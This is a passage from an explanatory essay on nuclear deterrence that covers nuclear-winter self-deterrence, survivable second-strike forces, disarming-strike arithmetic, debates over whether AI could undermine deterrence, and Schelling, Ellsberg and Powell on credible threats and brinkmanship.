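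A country's history may also affect how much damage would deter it. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and emerged as a superpower, which made American planners reluctant to assume that a smaller loss would deter it. However, Soviet leaders had not chosen those losses, so their endurance after the German invasion doesn't show what losses they would have accepted in a war they chose to start.

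### Damage that returns through the climate

These estimates include only the damage from retaliation. In the 1980s, scientists began to argue that a large nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how nuclear explosions could cool the climate. The heat of an explosion ignites buildings several kilometres away, and the blast breaks gas lines and starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain usually clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall changes and crops fail. It also damages the ozone layer.

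Part of this process occurred on a small scale after Canadian forest fires in 2017. Sunlight warmed the soot in the smoke, and the smoke rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months (Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere to Form a Persistent Plume*).

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues made the idea famous in *Nuclear Winter* (1983). They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures down to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons aimed at cities could cause severe cooling in their model. The model left out the oceans, which store heat and would keep coasts warmer. Three-dimensional models a few years later predicted much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests.

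Newer models again predict severe climate effects, mainly because the soot in them rises higher and stays up longer. Brian Toon, who had worked on the 1983 paper, and Alan Robock argued in *Self-Assured Destruction* (2012) that a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even without retaliation. If they are right, the attacker's own people would starve even if it destroyed every enemy missile on the ground.

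Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, used estimates of soot in models of climate, crops and fisheries. A war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-size weapons would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, kill 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food by the end of the second year. A war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes of soot and leave more than 5 billion people without food. These figures assume that international food trade stops and that people make only limited changes, such as eating some of the grain now fed to animals, and better preparation could save many of those people.

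Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger proposed a limit on arsenals in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018). They estimated that a country could use about 100 weapons before the effects on its own food supply became unacceptable, assuming that nobody retaliated. They also considered 100 enough to deter. If the United States used 1,000, they estimated that the after-effects would kill about fifty times as many Americans as died on 11 September 2001. Of the nine nuclear states, only Israel and North Korea now have fewer than 100 warheads.

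### The dispute about soot

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and the models differ on this. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire itself instead of assuming that the soot would rise. They modelled a Hiroshima-size explosion over an American suburb and scaled the result up to a hundred explosions. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the lasting effect on climate was small.

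Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that a suburb has much less to burn than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation ended while fuel remained. Reisner's group then simulated a much heavier fuel load and again found little soot in the stratosphere, partly because a dense fire can run short of oxygen. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that soot from areas with little fuel stayed low in the atmosphere, while soot from areas with dense fuel could rise high enough to cool the planet.

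Evidence from real fires doesn't settle the question either. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the more powerful one dropped on Nagasaki did not. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt Asian harvests, but the smoke stayed too low to do so.

Congress asked the National Academies to review how nuclear war would affect the climate. Their committee did no modelling, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the planet. It found that researchers know surprisingly little about how much material in cities could burn, how rubble burns and how high the smoke would rise. The uncertainty grows at each step from the explosion to the harvest. Many earlier studies had also assumed arsenals of tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer exist. The committee proposed that future studies model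 wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single explosion, with a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. The choice of targets matters for self-deterrence because an attack on missile silos in open farmland would burn far less than an attack on cities.

An attacker can take the worst estimates into account without believing them. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing several harvests would be a very large risk to take for a disputed province. But the risk can deter only leaders who have heard of it and take it seriously, and there is little evidence that leaders have considered it when planning their forces.

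Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, had to report to Congress on nuclear winter in 1985. He accepted that it was possible, stressed the uncertainties and concluded that it supported existing policy, including new weapons and research on missile defense. Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview that year, and Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to act. The United States and the Soviet Union began to cut their arsenals soon after 1985, but the Cold War was also ending, so Gorbachev's remark is weak evidence that climate research caused the cuts.

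No nuclear state has publicly limited its arsenal because of the effects nuclear war would have on the climate. When the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, only Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

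## Retaliation that survives an attack, and whether AI could end it

McNamara's plan required 400 warheads to reach the Soviet Union, but a surprise attack might destroy many American warheads before they could be launched. In the late 1950s most Western writers on nuclear war ignored this problem. They often compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the cost of its own life. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only "an insane adventurer" would attack.

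Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that, in one attack scenario, ten bombers would each have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even if they stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters. He argued that deterrence depended on the ability to strike second, which a country could not get just by matching the enemy's weapons, because one old atomic bomb might destroy a whole field of supersonic jets.

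Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. In a war it had to survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might by then be sheltered or evacuated. A bomber with an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has a 33% chance of clearing them all.

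Spreading the bombers out was expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one or better. Only about 4% of the bombers were in the air at any time, and some of those carried no bombs, though many people thought a third were always airborne and ready for combat.

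Wohlstetter thought even Soviet leaders who were not eager for war might attack if the alternative looked worse, for example a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe. He overestimated the immediate danger, since American satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But his reasoning applied equally to Soviet forces, which were far more exposed than American ones.

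### Why each side fears waiting

Vulnerable weapons can cause a war that neither side wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

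Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some probability P of attacking for a reason outside the model, such as madness or a mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph to its rival, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. The rival waits only if

P < 1 − h.

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a side will wait unless it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If a successful surprise attack is worth 95% as much as peace, a side will attack even if it thinks the other is only 6% likely to.

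Schelling had expected each side's fear to increase the other's. He found that calm players who know each other's P either wait or attack at once. But fear does build up gradually if the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it fires, which gives the other government more to fear.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) called a nuclear balance stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore thought Americans should try hard to find a way of detecting submarines while hoping that there wasn't one. Even undetectable Soviet submarines would make Americans safer, because a Soviet government confident that its submarines would survive an American first strike would have less reason to strike first itself.

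### American proposals to attack first

For years after 1945, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before it was able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners after the war, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first.

In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. In 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to provoke a war before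 the Soviet Union had many thermonuclear weapons. The head of the army objected that this would betray American principles. Eisenhower had raised a similar question in 1953, but he soon approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

Moral objections only partly explain American restraint in these years. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have invaded Western Europe in response. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm its rival within hours.

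### Submarines, silos and mobile launchers

American submarines began patrolling with Polaris nuclear missiles in 1960. From 1962 the Air Force put Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos, which an attacker had to hit almost directly to destroy. The Soviet Union later put missiles on trucks and trains. These forces made it much harder to carry out a disarming strike, meaning a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

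But each still had a weakness. An attacker knows exactly where the silos are. Missile trucks are hard to find on the road, but Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons in peacetime. Wohlstetter had already noted that Polaris submarines would be good at surviving an attack but might not receive the order to retaliate.

Schelling showed how much a larger arsenal could help a country keep its ability to retaliate. Suppose a country can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce it to 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it starts with 800, about 2,400. Two equal arsenals of 800 are therefore more stable than two of 200, and a disarmament treaty could make war more likely.

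This assumes that each missile carries one warhead. In the 1970s both superpowers began to deploy missiles that carried several. One missile with ten warheads could send two at each of five silos, so the side that fired first could destroy more missiles than it used.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker who fears retaliation from even one submarine has to destroy every launcher. If a country has N launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability k, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is k to the power N.

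| Chance of destroying each launcher (k) | All of 10 lost | All of 100 lost | All of 300 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each submarine, k, is 90%, at least one of ten at sea will probably survive, but if k is 99%, all ten will very likely be lost. Britain usually has just one on patrol, so its chance of losing its whole deterrent in a surprise attack is k.

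The reassuring numbers in the table hold only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. With 100 launchers and k at 90%, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 38,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single strike on the command system would stop any order from getting out. The chance of no retaliation is then just over 5%, nearly 1,900 times as high, and adding launchers hardly lowers it.

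A new way of detecting submarines would also invalidate the calculation, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design. Suppose the sensor has a 90% chance of working on all of them and a 10% chance of working on none. The attacker still destroys nine in ten on average, but now has a 90% chance of destroying the whole fleet, however large it is. If the victim has three different kinds of force, and each requires its own method with a 90% chance of working, the attacker's chance of complete success falls to 73%. Different kinds of launcher can therefore protect a country better than more of the same kind.

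### The claim of American nuclear primacy

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm any rival with a first strike. Russia's arsenal had decayed since the Cold War, China was modernizing its own slowly, and American missiles had become more accurate. They modeled a surprise peacetime attack with 2,890 American warheads on 799 Russian targets and gave it a reasonable chance of success. They thought an attack on alerted Russian forces would probably fail.

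*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) presents three critics' objections and Lieber and Press's reply. James Wirtz, one of the critics, argued that the assumptions in Lieber and Press's model determined its result. The model assumed that Russia's submarines would be in port, that its mobile missiles would be in garrison, and that its early-warning system would fail to give leaders enough time to fire. Wirtz argued that the United States would have no motive to take such a risk in peacetime, and that in a crisis Russia would send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles onto the roads. Russia might also use surviving short-range weapons against American bases in Europe and Japan. And because the attack would use almost all of the American strategic arsenal, it might leave the United States weaker than Britain or France.

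Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that American superiority had not stopped Iran and North Korea from pursuing nuclear programmes. Tom Sauer thought one accurate, invulnerable weapon was enough to deter, so he predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to restore the balance.

Lieber and Press replied that none of the three had questioned their finding that a disarming strike could work. This is hard to reconcile with Wirtz's complaint about their assumptions. But they were right to disagree with Sauer and expect a response. Sauer put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, about 30 of them with intercontinental range. China now has about 620, which makes a disarming strike against it much harder than in 2006.

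### Finding submarines

The recent debate is largely about whether AI could make such a strike possible again. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, discussed the possible methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, and doubt that any of them would work well enough. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that several methods together might work if one country had a large lead in AI.

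Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far through it, but the ocean distorts the sound and adds plenty of noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that two built to carry nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could combine many weak clues to a submarine's position, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the earth's magnetic field and the wake it leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites carrying radar and lidar. Radar can sometimes detect such wakes through cloud, and lidar measures depth with pulses of laser light. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

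Lidar can detect a stationary submarine, and Pimpale expects certain frequencies to reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. But if very clear water absorbed 2% of the light in each metre, only about 0.03% of a pulse would return from that depth, even if the submarine reflected it perfectly. At 5% a metre, about one billionth would return.

A single sighting of a submarine is also of limited use, because a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres half an hour later. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, an attacker might have to use many warheads across large stretches of ocean to be confident of destroying the submarine. This would especially constrain China, which has a smaller arsenal.

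Drones could trail submarines continuously, but most current ones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, where their navies can attack the drones. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

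Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In Winter-Levy's account, Soviet commanders were slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

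### Tracking mobile missiles

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, and states have plenty of pictures of them to train AI on, since China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could examine them much faster, which matters because a truck can move after a satellite photographs it.

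Suppose a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. If the attacker's last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warheads land, the truck could be anywhere within a 30-kilometre radius, and covering that area takes about 100 warheads. If the sighting is only 10 minutes old, about 11 are enough. Faster processing therefore greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, but it can't shorten the missile's flight time. The area also grows with the square of the truck's speed, so a truck twice as fast takes four times as many warheads to destroy.

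Most of the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage. A country can do all of this even if its AI is years behind, and good AI would help it plan better deceptions.

Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but notes that a surprise attack in peacetime would catch the trucks in their garrisons, where the attacker would not need to track them. Keeping more trucks on the road would close this gap but cause more accidents.

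### Disabling command

An attacker who could stop the order to retaliate would not have to find every weapon. American nuclear command consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and radio networks. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and AI does not change that. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way to stop the order, and the hardest for outsiders to assess.

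Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are simple and not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Pimpale doubts that even very capable AI could take over an early-warning system, but thinks it could find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay one.

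Delaying retaliation could be enough to prevent it if the attacker had time to destroy the remaining launchers. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders need more than fifteen to assess an attack and order a response.

The attacker would have to maintain secret access to an enemy's best-protected networks, perhaps for years, and discovery could start a war. The attacker could test its malware only on a model of the target built from incomplete intelligence. Cutting off the leadership also may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and Russia built a system to launch automatically.

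If the American president's sole authority to order a launch works as publicly described, it is the kind of single point of failure that invalidates the arithmetic above. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government that feared assassination by drones might give more people the power to launch. That would make retaliation more certain, but also make an unauthorized launch more likely.

### Intercepting the missiles that remain

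With missile defence, an attacker would not need to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike, because it could intercept some of those launched in retaliation. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage eleven warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping all of them, assuming independent misses and no decoys. By comparison, one American missile submarine can carry up to about 200 warheads.

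Decoys can be light and cheap because in space, with no air to slow them, they follow the same path as heavy warheads. An interceptor can avoid this problem by hitting the rocket while its engines are still burning, but they burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. Interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the earth. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

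Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. At that ratio they could stop about 60 similar missiles launched together from one area, which is about as many as four of Russia's newest submarines carry. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike, but it would not protect a country from a full Russian attack.

The argument then depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork, which might cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

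Pimpale gives rather thin evidence for such a large saving. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and building and launching make up the rest. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some of that, because much of the price of specialized parts pays for engineering work. But early cost estimates for new weapons have often been too low. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one American missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957.

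A defence also takes years to build, in full view of the rival, which can respond by building more missiles or finding other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

### Whether a lead in AI would be enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that deterrence would probably survive AI because an attacker has to destroy missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos all at once, without a rehearsal. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, since the system might have mistaken decoys for weapons, and an error could lead to the destruction of several cities.

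How complete the attack has to be is partly a political question. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the other 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

Pimpale's case depends on speed as well as cost. The longer study estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, probably in the mid-2030s. The rival could expand its arsenal in that time, but each new silo might cost more than the missile or interceptor needed to defeat it. Pimpale also thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making an attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

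Winter-Levy accepts that a very rapid advance could create dangerous periods when one side's weapons improve faster than the other can respond. But he expects armies and bureaucracies to adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it. Pimpale notes that physical experiments would limit the pace of weapons research no matter how capable AI became.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It predicts that arsenals will give countries time, and that the outcome will depend on whether a country can use that time to improve its own AI. China probably could, so the United States would never become certain enough to attack. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might fall so far behind economically that its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm and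 to pressure economically.

The Soviet collapse is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it did not disarm Moscow. Russia inherited the arsenal and still deters the United States, whose economy is about fifteen times as large. North Korea is even harder to reconcile with this view. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have had little success in making it give up anything it cares about.

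Even if all of these sources are wrong about the technology, their concern about how states will react to it could be justified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that countries which fear losing hidden weapons may feel pressure to use them first. In Schelling's model, this pressure grows as the value of surprise rises. A government's belief that its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it could create this pressure, even if the belief was false.

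### Evidence that would help decide

Contracts and budgets would show whether AI was lowering the price of an interceptor relative to that of a missile and its decoys, which makes this the easiest thing to check. Tests would have to include many missiles at once, with decoys the defenders had never seen, because hitting a single missile in a planned test is weak evidence of how a defense would perform in a war.

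Pimpale's scheme would also need thousands of new satellites, which other countries could count even if a disguise hid their purpose for a while. If such constellations appeared and defenders failed to respond within a few years, Pimpale's case would become much stronger. Defenders have sometimes moved fast. China built about 300 missile silos in roughly three years, within Pimpale's window of two to five years, though silos are the easiest launchers to find.

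Navies can test new sensors on their own submarines. They keep the results secret, but their later spending offers some evidence of what they found. The United States is now building missile submarines meant to serve into the 2080s, which suggests that its navy doesn't expect submarines to become easy to find soon. This is only modest evidence, since large weapons programmes are hard to stop. A sudden shift of money from submarines to truck-mounted missiles or bombers would be much stronger evidence that submarines were becoming easier to find.

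Russia is a test of whether nuclear arsenals protect a country only temporarily. If it keeps its forces secure with decoys, tunnels and imported or copied AI while falling further behind economically, a country may not need advanced AI of its own to keep a deterrent.

Software that gets more out of intelligence a country already collects would be much harder to observe, because it needs no new satellites or interceptors. Winter-Levy thinks other states might not know that such a breakthrough had happened, and would then have no reason to start moving their launchers.

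## Threats too destructive to carry out

A country whose submarines nobody can find is able to retaliate, but deterrence also requires its enemy to believe that it would. Suppose Soviet missiles had destroyed most American cities. The threat of retaliation would already have failed to prevent the attack. Destroying Soviet cities in return would not have brought anyone back, and it might have led the Soviet Union to destroy the remaining American towns with any missiles it had held in reserve. A president who cared only about the future would have had no reason to retaliate, and a Soviet leader who expected that might have attacked.

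The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg analysed threats that the threatener would rather not carry out in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). In his game, the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish resistance or accept it. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so a rational threatener will accept resistance, and a victim who foresees this will resist. Ellsberg described four ways to make the threat believable anyway. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler seemed irrational because he really was.

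The problem is less serious than it looks when the threat is to avenge one's own cities. Leaders may want revenge, officers may follow standing orders, and the threat can deter an attacker who is sure of neither. If an attacker would gain 1 from an unpunished surprise attack and lose 999 if the victim retaliated, a one in a thousand chance of retaliation is enough to reduce the expected gain to zero.

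### Threats on behalf of an ally

A country that has lost its cities gains nothing by retaliating but has little left to lose, whereas a country that retaliates on behalf of an ally may still have its own cities at risk. If Soviet armies had overrun West Germany in 1970, American cities would have been intact, and a president who responded with nuclear weapons would have risked them for territory already lost. Charles de Gaulle doubted that any president would trade New York for Paris, which was one of his reasons for wanting a French bomb.

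Allies protected by a nuclear threat have to believe it too, and they may be harder to convince than the enemy. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, estimated that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans.

The United States tried to make such threats believable by stationing troops where Soviet forces would have to attack them. The garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for Washington to back down. A Soviet attack would have started a fight between the superpowers, and neither could have been certain where it would end.

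### Threatening a risk

That uncertainty is the basis of what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still credibly threaten to do something that might lead to one, such as sending an armed convoy through a roadblock or putting bombers on alert. Each step adds a small chance that a local commander will open fire or that someone will misread a radar screen. Both sides share the danger, so the side less willing to bear it faces more pressure. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where a person may slip without deciding to jump.

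How much danger is worth accepting depends on the stakes. Suppose standing firm wins a prize worth V unless there is a disaster, which costs D, and yielding gives 0. If the risk of disaster is r, standing firm is worth (1 − r)V − rD on average. This is positive as long as

r < V/(V + D).

The table takes V as 1. The last column supposes that a thousand leaders each run the highest risk worth running.

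| Cost of disaster (D) | Highest risk worth running | Expected loss from disaster at that risk | Result of 1,000 contests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 100 disasters, costing 900 in all |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 | 10 disasters, costing 990 in all |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 disaster, costing 999 |

When leaders compete for a prize, more destructive weapons make them accept less risk, so disasters become rarer. But each disaster is worse by about the same factor, so the expected damage stays close to the value of the prize and doesn't necessarily fall as weapons become more destructive.

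Greater destructiveness can deter confrontations if leaders can't make the risk as small as they like. Suppose even the mildest confrontation carries a 0.5% risk of disaster. A leader would still enter it if the disaster were 99 times as large as the prize, but would give way at once if it were 999 times as large. If both sides reasoned like this, there would be no contest. But very small risks are hard to judge. A leader who faces a disaster 999 times as large as the prize and can't tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk may run the 1% risk, with an expected loss of about ten times the prize.

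Leaders usually lose something by yielding, too. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003), the highest acceptable risk is (V + S)/(V + D), where V is the gain from winning, S is the loss from submitting and D is the loss from disaster. If V is 1 and D is 99, raising S from 0 to 1 doubles the highest acceptable risk from 1% to 2%. A public promise not to yield, which is a forfeit in Ellsberg's sense, raises S. It makes a leader willing to run more risk, and the leader may have to run that risk if the opponent does not give way.

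### How sure the victim must be

The same fraction applies to someone deciding whether to give in to a threat. Ellsberg called it the victim's critical risk. If the victim thinks the threatener is more likely than this to carry out the threat, giving in is the better choice, and the threat succeeds. A more destructive threat lowers the critical risk, but it helps the threatener only if it doesn't lower the perceived risk even more.

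*"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg 1970) applied this to the American bombing of North Vietnam. By early 1965 the United States was using gradually increasing force to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South, and some officials seem to have been thinking of the successful pressure on Khrushchev over Cuba. Ellsberg, who had worked on both crises, thought the comparison was misleading. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles without endangering its regime. North Vietnam's leaders cared far more about the South than American officials supposed, so their critical risk was much higher. They also had less reason to believe the larger threats, and Washington could do little to change either.

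Even certain punishment won't make a government yield if it would rather keep fighting while being bombed than accept the demand. Three years of bombing did not make Hanoi give in. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and North Vietnam had none, so Washington could have threatened almost unlimited damage, but such a threat was not believable enough to matter.

Ellsberg used the same term for the decision to launch a first strike in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960). There, the critical risk is how likely the Soviet Union would have to think an American attack was before it preferred to attack first. It equals

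(peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first),

where each term is the value of that outcome to the Soviet Union. If peace is worth 0, striking first −60 and being struck first −100, the critical risk is 60%.

A blackmailer wants the victim's critical risk to be low, but a country that fears a first strike wants its rival's to be high. Additional weapons can therefore be harmful if they lower the rival's critical risk. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A surprise attack could have destroyed them easily, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the Soviet value for being struck first fell from −100 to −150, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 60% to 40%, and a less convincing warning would be enough to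 make the Soviets attack.

### Who gives way

Powell treats a nuclear crisis as an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. Each privately decides how much risk of disaster it will accept before backing down. The risk rises until one side reaches its limit and quits. The other side wins the prize, but both have run the same risk.

A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would accept if doing so were sure to make the other side back down. If both sides know whose resolve is greater, there is no crisis. The less resolute side can't win and would only endanger itself by trying, so it gives way at the start or never makes a challenge. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. The longer neither backs down, the more resolute each learns the other to be, until one decides that holding on is no longer worthwhile.

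States in this model usually stop well short of their limits. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because accepting more would make victory only somewhat more likely while raising the chance of disaster. A state presses harder if its opponent thinks the state is tough, and less hard if it thinks the opponent is tough, so both have a reason to build a reputation for stubbornness.

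Some historians object that real leaders in nuclear crises were frightened and cautious, unlike leaders engaged in brinkmanship. Powell replies that leaders don't have to be bold for the model to apply. They may hate every increase in the risk and still find backing down worse. His model also explains how a small nuclear state could deter a much stronger one. If the United States tried to overthrow a regime that had a few nuclear weapons, the regime would be fighting for its survival and the United States usually would not, so the regime would accept more risk.

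Powell applied the model to missile defence and concluded that a defence makes the United States willing to press harder in a crisis, because it reduces the expected harm if the crisis goes wrong. Unless the defence is extremely effective, this raises the chance that nuclear weapons will hit the country, even if American leaders understand how well the defence works. The formula above gives the same result in a simple case. Cutting the harm from a disaster from 99 to 49.5 raises the highest acceptable risk from 1% to almost 2%, and the expected damage at that limit hardly changes.

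Similarly, in Barry Nalebuff's model, if crises become dangerous more quickly, both sides back down sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same.

All of this requires a danger that leaders can't stop at will. Powell acknowledges that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control as his theory requires, though later research on accidents and nuclear command has supplied some. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that someone still has to choose to use the weapons, however tense the crisis. If leaders can always stop, threatening to risk war is not much more believable than threatening to start one. Pauly and McDermott make one exception, for a doomsday machine that already exists.

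### Commitment by machine

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. It would be connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States, and if the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set it off. Because the computer would act automatically, no president would have to make a pointless and suicidal decision.

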